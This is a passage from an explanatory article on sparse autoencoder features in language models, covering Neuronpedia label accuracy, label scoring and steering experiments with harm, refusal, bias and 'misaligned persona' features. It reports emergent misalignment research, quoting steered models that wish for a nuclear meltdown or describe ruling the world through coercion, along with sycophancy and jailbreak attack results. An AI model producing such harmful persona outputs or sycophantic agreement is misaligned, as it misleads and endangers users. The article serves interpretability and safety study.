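As k grows, this limit shrinks exponentially, while the cue is comparatively easy to keep. Murder has a few stock words but can be described in countless ways, so the argument might apply to it too. However, the argument assumes an idealized SAE, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments rather than as proof of what real SAEs do.

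Contrast can also be used just to shortlist features. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares how active a feature is in a target collection of texts and in other collections, mainly to discard features for grammar and boilerplate. A separate step then checks whether passages from the target and other collections actually contain the proposed concept.

### Taking a steering vector apart

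It is also possible to start from a vector that is already known to change the model's behavior and ask which features it contains. In 2024 *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model. The method looks for a handful of features whose decoder directions add up to roughly the original vector v:

v ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_k d_k

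The refusal vector came from a modified copy of Phi-3 that no longer refused harmful requests. Two features were enough to rebuild it. The text that activated one most strongly contained obscene material, and the other seemed to respond to apologies. Removing the rebuilt vector from the model worked better than removing the original, and did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

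The researchers also subtracted the average feature activations on harmless texts from those on harmful ones, and the top two features were the same pair. This agreement is encouraging because one method depends on what the features add to the model and the other on what makes them fire. The evidence is still thin, since the tests used only 100 samples and one automated judge of safety, and the results got worse with either more or fewer features.

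Features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were harder to find. The researchers computed the sycophancy vector from multiple-choice answers, and the features they found seemed to reflect that format. One responded to answers, including wrong ones, another to text that follows a choice, and a third perhaps to repeated phrases. Steering with the rebuilt vector made Phi-3 say it agreed with eating candy for every meal and then explain why this was a bad idea. In Gemma and Gemma 2, no small combination of features reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

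The feature for repeated phrases also fired most strongly on the correct answer for 56.1% of MMLU questions, but this is weak evidence for labeling it "truth". Three other features did equally well, and all the sycophancy features were much worse at picking out correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

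## How are the labels written, and how well do they describe the features?

Language models write Neuronpedia's labels, basing each one on a small number of passages. The labels often fit those passages, but it is less certain that they fit the rest of a feature's activations. Recent measurements of the labels' accuracy range from encouraging to very poor.

### From passages to a label

A second language model labels each feature by reading its top-activating examples, which show how strongly the feature fires on each token, and writing a short description. Neuronpedia's older method, oai_token-act-pair, comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The method lists the tokens of a passage one per line, each followed by its strength. For a feature that fires on moral criticism, the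 passage "It was immoral and wrong" might become "It" at 0, "was" at 0, "immoral" at 8, "and" at 0 and "wrong" at 6.

A feature's label depends on which model writes it. Neuronpedia shows three labels for one feature of Gemma 2B, an early Google model. GPT-4o-mini described it as "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both labeled it as being about place names. For another feature, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both gave labels about small and medium-sized businesses. GPT-4o-mini wrote the "ethics" label for feature 3614, so a label from a second model would be a useful check.

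### Adding the promoted tokens

The older method doesn't show the labeling model which tokens a feature promotes. In one example from *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), the old label for a feature was a mix of locations, political words and code, but the tokens it promotes are all cities. A new method that included those tokens labeled it "cities". Another feature fires just before the number 8. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested only "citation numbers" when using the older method, while the new method gave "say 8".

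A later version, np_acts-logits-general, appears on many recent pages. According to Neuronpedia, it shows the labeling model 24 tokens around each peak activation, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. It gives fewer instructions than earlier methods and relies more on the labeling model's intelligence.

These newer methods ask for very short labels. Lin warned that the first of them might miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, though no example had turned up by June 2025. Moral features could plausibly provide one, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knows, which a story may establish several sentences earlier. A labeling model that sees only 24 tokens would see an ordinary sentence about, say, a hospital, and would probably label the feature "hospitals".

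Some failures are much cruder. The label of one feature in Gemma 3 27B is hundreds of words of unfinished notes by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small Google model that wrote the label. It had been looking for a pattern in passages containing words such as "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG". Other labels from the same batch are "M" and "study what". Visitors will notice that these labels are wrong, but they are less likely to notice errors in a fluent label.

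### Features 5494 and 787

The labeling method affects what a reader can conclude about a feature. Feature 5494 at layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B comes from Llama Scope, and Neuronpedia labels it "concepts related to morality and ethical reasoning". GPT-4o-mini wrote this label with the older method. The token the feature promotes most is " Kant", the name of a philosopher famous for his ethics. Other promoted tokens include " nou", "179", " max", " Raw" and " Architect". " Kant" scores 0.08 and the next tokens 0.07, so it could easily rank first by chance.

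The page also gives an activation density of 0.004%, or about one token in 25,000. Its dataset has 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, so the feature fired on only 110 to 140 tokens, perhaps in far fewer passages. People surely discuss morality more often than that, which suggests the label is too broad. "Kantian ethics" would fit both the density and the top token, but this is a guess.

Feature 787 at layer 40 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B comes from Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia labels it "harmful deceptive malicious". The ten tokens the feature promotes most include " harmful", " dangerous", " malicious", the Chinese for "harmful" and the Indonesian for "dangerous".

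This match is not independent support for the label, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was given the promoted tokens before it wrote the label with np_acts-logits-general. GPT-4o-mini was not given the promoted tokens for feature 5494, so a match there would have been better evidence. The tokens do support the claim that feature 787 pushes the model toward words for harm.

They don't support "deceptive", because none of the ten is a word for deception. Some of the passages may involve deception, or the labeling model may have added a word that often appears alongside "harmful" and "malicious". Either way, a search for "deception" could well return this feature. Before relying on the feature, a researcher should enter some harmless deceptions in the test box, such as a friend keeping a surprise party secret, and some harms that involve no deception, such as a landslide.

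The contrast between the two pages may have little to do with morality. Another Llama Scope feature is labeled "concepts related to scoring and evaluation criteria" on Neuronpedia, but it promotes "hood", " sic" and " Happy". A Gemma Scope feature with a similar label promotes " score", " scores" and " scoring". Llama Scope features may generally affect the output less directly than Gemma Scope features, although a few examples can't establish this.

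### Scoring a label by simulation

OpenAI's method also provides a way to score labels. A language model called the simulator reads the label, without seeing the real activations, and predicts the feature's strength on each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the actual strengths a and the predicted strengths p:

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √(Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(p_t − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens t. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real strengths, and 0 means they are unrelated.

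In the earlier example, "It was immoral and wrong", the actual strengths are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. If the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5, the averages are 2.8 and 3. The top of the fraction is then 68 and the bottom is √(60.8 × 80), or about 69.7, so the score is about 0.98.

This looks excellent, but "words of moral criticism" and "descriptions of wrongdoing" could both lead to these predictions. A sentence such as "He sold his sister's medicine" would separate the two labels, because it describes a wrong without moral vocabulary. If the feature doesn't fire on it, a simulator given "words of moral criticism" should predict zeros, and the score over all ten words stays at 0.98. A simulator given "descriptions of wrongdoing" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 5, which lowers the score to 0.60.

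The scoring passages would probably not include that sentence. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, researchers usually combine a feature's top-activating passages with random ones. The sentence can't be among the top passages if the feature doesn't fire on it, and a small random sample is unlikely to contain anything similar. The label "descriptions of wrongdoing" would therefore keep its high score despite being wrong.

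EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, illustrates the same weakness with a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

### Cheaper tests

Simulation is also expensive, so EleutherAI developed tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens the label describes. The 2024 estimates in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* show the difference in cost for 100,000 features, with 100 passages each:

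| Test | Llama 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires probabilities that companies with closed models don't provide, so the last row is more realistic for Claude. Writing labels costs an estimated $200 per million features. By these figures, even a fuzzing test with 100 passages costs over 30 times as much as the label it checks.

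Neuronpedia offers a version of fuzzing. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* defines the score as balanced accuracy:

score = (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected) / 2

The stated settings use ten passages from each of ten bands of activation strength, plus 100 passages on which the feature doesn't fire, so a model that accepted every passage would score 0.5. Including weak activations makes the test fairer than using only the strongest.

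The test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but most features fire rarely. Suppose the scoring model uses a label to judge 90% of each kind correctly, and the feature fires in one passage in a hundred. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the model would correctly accept 90 of the 100 activating ones and wrongly accept 990 of the other 9,900. Even with a label that scores 0.9, only about one in twelve of the accepted passages would activate the feature.

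Most of the non-activating passages are also too easy. Testing a "betrayal" label on a recipe gives very little evidence about whether the feature would fire on a broken promise. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are weak evidence of a label's precision, and suggests using passages that activate features with similar directions. For a betrayal feature, these might be about guilt, divorce or espionage.

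EleutherAI also tried the reverse test, in which a language model reads the label and writes ten passages that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of about 300 GPT-2 labels, the passages did not activate the feature. Some labels may have left out essential context, or the model may have written poor examples. The test suits moral features because the model can write examples of lying and betrayal that don't resemble the original passages.

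### What the scores are worth

Human ratings of labels agree moderately with automated scores. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, human raters judged how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

EleutherAI also compared human and automated labels and concluded that they were similar. One team member, Gonçalo Paulo, labeled 35 GPT-2 features, while language models labeled 350. In 2023, OpenAI had found that even GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Labeling models have improved since then, but one person's labels for 35 features are too few to show that the models have caught up. EleutherAI notes that the scores may also miss some of what people value in a label.

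A flaw in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests makes their scores harder to interpret. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 GPT-2 features. The program that prepared the passages marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that counted the marks without reading the label or the text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The rule needed to know in advance how many marks the non-activating passages had, but a version without this information still reached 0.905.

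The language models may not have used this shortcut. When Chen repeated the test without it, the score of the one model tested changed by only 0.001. In a separate test, Chen cut passages at random points so that the position of the peak provided no clue. Another scoring model's predictions then had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, which fell to 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features. The labels clearly contain information about when features fire, but 0.331 is a modest correlation. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is also less impressive because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

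### Good scores from untrained models

A good score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in the label either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on five versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- The normal trained model.
- A model whose weights were all random, with the same average and spread as the trained weights.
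- A similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was larger in the smallest model.

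A random, untrained model still processes each word in a consistent way, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single word, and those are easy to label. For example, one feature fired on "tasks" and another on "small". Some labels sound much more sophisticated than the features they describe. Llama labeled one feature "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". That feature fired on "Stark" in all of its top passages, which were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Similarly, a feature for the word "moral" in a random model could get a label about ethical reasoning and a high score.

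Heap and colleagues found that, in later layers, the trained model's features fired on a wider variety of tokens than those of the random models. Some of these varied features also had accurate labels, a combination the random models lacked, so the paper doesn't conclude that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models. The experiment covers one family of models and one labeling model, and its main results are averages. It suggests checking how many different words activate a moral feature. A feature that fires on "cheated", "lied" and "kept the change" is more interesting than one that fires only on "immoral".

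### How the dataset shapes a label

A labeling model can describe only the text it is given. For feature 5494, that text came from SlimPajama, a large text collection. For feature 787, Neuronpedia used passages from conversations with chatbots. In these conversations, people sometimes ask for help with something dangerous, and the chatbot refuses and explains why. If a feature responded to refusals, most of its passages would also mention harm, and the labeling model might well label it "harmful". News reports about floods and assaults would help distinguish a feature that responds to refusals from one that responds to harm, because they describe harm without a refusal.

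*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that, in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of features per layer never fired on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. Only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. It therefore helps to try more than one dataset before deciding that a feature for a rare moral concept is dead.

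The same paper found that using the SAE's own training data made little difference to the labels' average score. That is somewhat reassuring, but a test on one kind of text can't show whether a label holds on another. Chen cites earlier evidence of this problem from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), which found that explanations depend on the data used to find the top activations.

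Even within one dataset, the choice of passages affects the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be precise but too narrow, and do worse on weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range of activations cover more but can become too vague to be useful.

### How often the labels are right

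The most direct measurement of label accuracy comes from Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*. They checked by hand 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 262,000 features for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top-activating passages had no coherent pattern, so no short label could have been accurate. Among the other 45, they judged Neuronpedia's label accurate for 23, or 11.5% of the full sample, and inaccurate for 22.

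With only 45 coherent features in the sample, the true share of such features with accurate labels could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 65%. The sample also comes from one dictionary, and random features may be worse than the ones people select. Someone looking for a moral feature would probably reject a page whose passages have nothing in common. But if the result carries over, the label on a coherent page would still be wrong about half the time.

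Meng and colleagues also noticed that good labels were more common among features with low index numbers. Gemma Scope 2's training gives these features priority in reconstructing the activations. Feature 787 is near the start of a dictionary of about 65,000 features, which is weak evidence that its label is good.

Another experiment, which used no labels, found much more coherent features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) looked at four passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 64% of the time across 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 78% on the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

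The two results are hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose used SAEs for a model with only 135 million parameters, and picking out one odd passage is easier than finding a pattern clear enough to name. Their test can still help explain a low score. If people can spot the odd passage but the label scores badly, the label is probably the problem. If they can't spot it, a better label may not exist.

Labels can be very accurate when researchers select the best ones. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether features would fire on passages, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30. But the features were a random half of the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical labels. It does suggest that people who know a subject could test moral labels the same way, with passages chosen to include wrongdoing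 described in plain words.

Even a correct label may not identify a particular feature. McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Neuronpedia's nearly identical "ethics" labels for features 3614 and 9147 of Gemma 2 2B have the same problem. Both labels could be accurate, but a researcher couldn't tell from them which feature fires on a broken promise.

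## What does steering with a moral or harm feature show?

Steering can show that a feature's direction changes a model's output, but not that the feature's label is right or that the model relies on the feature without steering. Experiments with features for bias, refusal and harmful personas have found that steering changes outputs, often with side effects that people wouldn't expect from the labels.

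### Adding to a feature or fixing it

The simplest method adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction d to the residual stream x at one layer:

x′ = x + s d

The number s is the steering strength. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, with x = (3, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and s = 5. Then:

x′ = (3, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5)

The direction has length 1, so the push has length 5, which is larger than the original activation's length of about 3.2. A push this large may give the later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

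The other method fixes, or "clamps", the feature at a chosen strength a, whatever its current strength z. The SAE's copy of the activations includes the term z d. Clamping replaces that term with a d and leaves the rest alone, including the part of the activations that the SAE failed to copy:

x′ = x − z d + a d = x + (a − z) d

If the feature in the example is at z = 2, fixing it at a = 5 adds only 3 d and gives (4.8, 3.4). The same setting adds the full 5 d on a token where the feature is inactive, and nothing where the feature is already at 5. Fixing a feature at zero, which researchers call ablation, removes it wherever it is active and has no effect elsewhere.

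Adding a negative multiple is different from switching a feature off. With s = −5, a feature with strength 2 contributes −3 d. The SAE cannot produce this because its feature strengths are never negative.

Steering strengths from different experiments are also hard to compare. Templeton and colleagues give theirs as multiples of a feature's highest recorded activation, while others give the raw value of s or a. A strength of 5 may have no effect on one model but severely degrade another's output.

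### What a demonstration leaves out

Neuronpedia uses the additive method by default. On its steering page, a visitor chooses a model, finds a feature by its label, sets the strength with a slider and types a message. The normal reply appears on the left and the steered one on the right. Other settings control the randomness of the replies and multiply all the strengths at once. A seed lets the visitor reproduce the output, and a "Share" button creates a link to the chat.

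The page also lets users cap how far the activations can go in a given direction. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, present a demonstration that caps the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make its replies less harmful and less sycophantic. They invite visitors to try to break it, which is a better test than looking for a reply that confirms the label.

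Most demonstrations get no such test. If one steered reply in ten looks striking by chance, someone who tries 20 combinations of feature, strength and prompt has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. If they then share a link to that reply, readers don't see the other 19.

People also choose the steering strength by eye, and small changes in strength can change the output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope features from Neuronpedia. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature, it completed it with soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health made the model's favorite drink coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Publishing only the tennis reply at 2 and the coffee reply at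 5 would make both features seem reliable.

Even a consistent steering effect can support the wrong label. One feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", so it also responds to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, fires on "mor", including in "morals", and steering with it affects words containing those letters. Someone who tested only moral vocabulary could easily mistake it for a moral feature.

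Ronge and colleagues looked for problems and used one random seed, so their examples don't show how common such failures are. They also found features that worked well. Steering with a feature for regret and sadness, for instance, turned a prompt about the best thing that ever happened to someone into a melancholy story.

Steering with an "ethics" feature may change a model's wording without changing its advice, so a good test requires the model to choose. For example, someone could ask Gemma whether to keep the money in a lost wallet and count how often the steered model recommends returning it.

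Even formal studies sometimes measure a model's wording rather than its conduct. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether features can make Qwen3, an Alibaba model, refuse requests. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so one that says "I'm sorry" and then gives instructions for making a bomb would count.

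### Controls that would help

The most useful addition to a steering demonstration is a control that applies an equally large push along a random feature at the same layer. This checks whether the effect comes merely from disturbing the model.

Steering with random features can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features that are more active when a model answers correctly. As a control, the researchers steered with the same number of random features per layer. Accuracy on MMLU was 28.66% when the model had to choose one of the four answer letters, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and fell to 6.29% when the model could write anything. Shuffling the correct and incorrect labels before selecting features gave 28.63%, so the selection procedure alone did not produce good results.

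For a fair comparison, a random control should change as many features as the steering does, and change the activations by as much. *REINS* (2026), a study of refusal, uses a control that sets randomly chosen features to zero. But most features are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Zeroing ten random features may therefore have almost no effect, while zeroing ten features chosen because they are active has a large one.

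Graders should not know which replies were steered with the feature under test. A grader who has read the label "deception" may see deception in an evasive answer. Steered text is often odd enough to recognize, so it would help to mix in replies steered with random features.

Testing a steered model on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and general knowledge questions, can show whether steering has damaged it. Strong steering damaged the model in Murdych's murder experiment.

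### Twenty-nine features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the effects of steering rather than demonstrate them with examples. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet and steered with each one at strengths between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Steering between −5 and 5 barely lowered MMLU scores for any of the features, but scores fell sharply outside that range.

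Ronge and colleagues point out that this "sweet spot" doesn't show that steering works, since a feature with no effect would also leave MMLU scores intact. This criticism of the MMLU result is fair, but Anthropic also measured bias and political answers within the same range and found large changes.

The bias test was BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias. Many of its questions don't give enough information to answer, so a model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype. Anthropic's automated method had labeled one feature "Gender bias awareness". Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest that the feature would reduce gender bias. The same change also increased the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

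Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasized gender. Anthropic's feature labels also describe only the topic of the text on which a feature fires. Steering with a feature that fires on discussions of discrimination could make a model more discriminatory, less discriminatory, or just more likely to mention discrimination.

Steering with political features had similar side effects. When Anthropic raised a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5, Claude chose anti-abortion answers 50% more often, but it also chose anti-immigration answers 21.6% more often. A feature about immigration changed the immigration answers by only 3.9%, so someone choosing between the two features by label would have picked the one with the smaller effect on those answers.

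As Anthropic had hoped, turning up the "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce bias in all nine categories. At strength 5, the second feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%.

A model can also lower its bias score on BBQ by becoming noncommittal, because "not enough information" is often the right answer. This might explain part of the neutrality feature's effect, since steering with it may slightly reduce accuracy on BBQ. It is less likely to explain the effect of the multiple-perspectives feature, which reduced bias without reducing accuracy.

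The study covered 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers to each. Steering affected how Claude processed the questions as well as how it answered them. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of steering, so it isn't clear that steering offered finer control than instructions.

Later work suggests that a bias can affect decisions without having a feature of its own. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), steering a Gemma model shifted its decisions on mortgage applications, which indicates that demographic information inside the model can influence them. The researchers then searched Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at four layers for features that differed between prompts about Black and White applicants, after accounting for information relevant to credit. None isolated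 race, perhaps because the information is spread across many features. Finding no feature in a search for "racial bias" is therefore poor evidence that a model's decisions are fair.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

Refusal is easier to connect to behavior than bias awareness, because a model either helps with a harmful request or doesn't. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. This left fewer than 100 of the 24,576 features as candidates.

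They then tested the candidate features at a fixed strength of 12 on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. They needed this test because features for fire, bottles or polite language could also be active in the refusal. Feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently. The table compares it with a written instruction to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Written instruction |
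|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success of attacks over several messages | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The feature clearly affects refusal. The Wild Guard figures may slightly overstate its effect, because the researchers chose the feature using Wild Guard prompts. But it also helped against a separate set of attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several messages.

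Steering showed little sign of making Phi-3 better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At strength 10, its refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 35 on safe ones. At strength 12, it refused most safe prompts. "Refuses" would therefore be a more accurate label for the feature than "recognizes harm".

The loss of general ability seems to come from this kind of steering rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so Phi-3 was not simply declining to do mathematics. On MMLU, the steered model became much more likely to choose answer C. To check whether safety features were unusually damaging, they also steered with a feature for Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more than steering with the refusal feature, and in one reply Phi-3 credited Alan Turing with creating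 the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

An initial test on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. Steering might hurt performance less if it used larger dictionaries with more specific features, or if it were applied only when a separate classifier flagged a request as possibly harmful.

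*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a way to partly predict how easily a feature can be steered before running any experiments. The method measures how many other decoder directions lie close to the feature's own and how similar the closest one is. At layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, it would rank a steerable feature above an unsteerable one about 82% of the time. It works less well in deep layers. It is not yet known whether the method can also predict side effects, which for a refusal feature is more important than predicting steerability.

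Written instructions are a strong alternative to steering. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares them with an automatic steering tool from Goodfire, using ten goals and 30 prompts for each of two Llama models. Instructions produced the desired behavior without making the replies less coherent. Steering alone had a weaker effect on behavior and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Instructions also do better on AxBench, a larger benchmark. Steering can still be useful for studying a feature, but instructions are probably the better first thing to try for someone who just wants a more cautious chatbot.

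### The "misaligned persona" features

Anthropic and O'Brien's team steered models that were otherwise behaving normally. Another approach is to take a model that has started giving harmful answers and look for the features that changed. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi and Chen did this by further training chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, which also made them give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI had already traced it in GPT-4o to a small number of features for undesirable personas.

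Arditi and Chen trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the original models. They ran each model on medical questions before and after the harmful training, and took the activations just before the reply began:

Δ = average activation after training − average activation before training

They ranked the features by the cosine similarity between Δ and each decoder direction, and kept the top 200, without using any labels.

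To test each feature's effect, they wrote 32 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. For example, one question asks whether to keep or return $500 found in a lost wallet. They steered with each feature at a range of strengths and recorded the largest change in the probability of the harmful answer. They excluded strengths at which the two answer letters had a combined probability below one half, because the model's output was then too far from the question.

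The effects were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. Arditi and Chen then chose ten features per model by hand, from layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen. They based their choices on the steering results, Claude's labels, and Claude's ratings of each feature's relevance to misalignment.

Some of the steered replies are alarming. Feature 87027 in Llama fires on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an evil character without safeguards. When a user offered to grant the steered model one wish, the reply was a request for a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. Another feature fires on text about abusive relationships. With that feature turned up, Llama's reply described how it would rule the world by isolating people who disobeyed and making them feel guilty.

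These individual replies are only demonstrations, but Arditi and Chen also tested the features in the opposite direction. They set the ten features to zero in each harmfully trained model and generated 64 replies to each of eight questions. A language model graded the replies for alignment and coherence. Removing the features significantly reduced the rate of harmful replies, though not to zero, and did not make the replies less coherent. This is better evidence than the individual replies because it suggests that the features contributed to harmful behavior the models already had.

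The post doesn't report removing ten other features for comparison. Random features would be a weak control, since most would probably be inactive. A better control would be ten features from the same top 200 that seemed unrelated to misalignment, because those also shifted during the harmful training.

Arditi and Chen acknowledge several problems, including that a feature that merely favors the letter A could do well on the 32 questions without having anything to do with misalignment. The shift toward C in Phi-3 shows that steering can push a model toward a particular letter. Reversing the order of the answers would be an easy way to check for this.

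They were also surprised that the ten Llama features became stronger in a model trained on good medical advice, although less than in the one trained on bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat training suppresses these features and that any further training weakens the suppression. If so, a rise in an "evil persona" feature would be an unreliable sign of harmful training, because harmless training could also cause it.

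The main results came from one training run per model. After a reader asked whether another run would select the same features, Arditi and Chen repeated the training with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features appeared in all three runs, including all ten highlighted features. In Qwen, 158 of the top 200 appeared in all three, but only five of the ten highlighted features did. The selection is therefore fairly stable for this medical dataset, though Arditi and Chen did not test other kinds of harmful training.

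Neuronpedia began hosting these SAEs in September 2025. According to its *Fall Update*, they cover seven layers of each model. Arditi and Chen trained them on a mixture of general text, chatbot conversations and a small amount of harmful material. This mixture may be an advantage over older collections. In an initial comparison, SAEs trained only on general text seemed to have fewer features related to misalignment.

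OpenAI researchers have since studied misalignment features by suppressing them in a misaligned model to see whether its behavior improved, and strengthening them in a well-behaved model to see whether it got worse. Testing both directions helps because steering that simply damages a model might make a well-behaved one worse, but is less likely to improve a misaligned one. GPT-5 graded the replies. Many of the features were close to words such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

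### Useful features with unpromising labels

A search for "harm" would miss several of Arditi and Chen's features. One Llama feature fires on opposites and antonyms, and another on requests for nonsense. In Qwen, the highlighted feature most closely aligned with the change was for sarcasm.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) provides similar evidence. Morise compared how often features fire on harmful and harmless replies to dangerous requests, then calculated which combination of features would move Llama 3.1 8B toward the harmless replies. The method does not use feature labels. In tests with jailbreak prompts, a language model rated the best version 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness and the alternatives, including no steering, between 4.47 and 4.79. The best version also scored highest for fluency.

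This study bears only indirectly on individual harm features and their labels, because it doesn't test them. Morise read the passages that most strongly activated the ten most influential features. Only four were obviously related to safety, for example because they fired on text about illegal weapons or on phrases that begin a refusal. The other six fired on ordinary conversational phrases, including "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Morise suggests they influence the tone and scope of the conversation. A visitor searching Neuronpedia for "harm" or "safety" would probably have missed most of them.

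## Do deception and harm features respond when a model lies or meets a harmful request?

A lie detector has to respond to most lies and to little else. Few people have checked whether the deception features on Neuronpedia do either. In the most direct published test, features chosen by their labels mostly missed the lies. Harmful requests are easier to detect. A simple classifier trained on examples can recognize them almost perfectly, but single features do much worse.

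### Precision and recall

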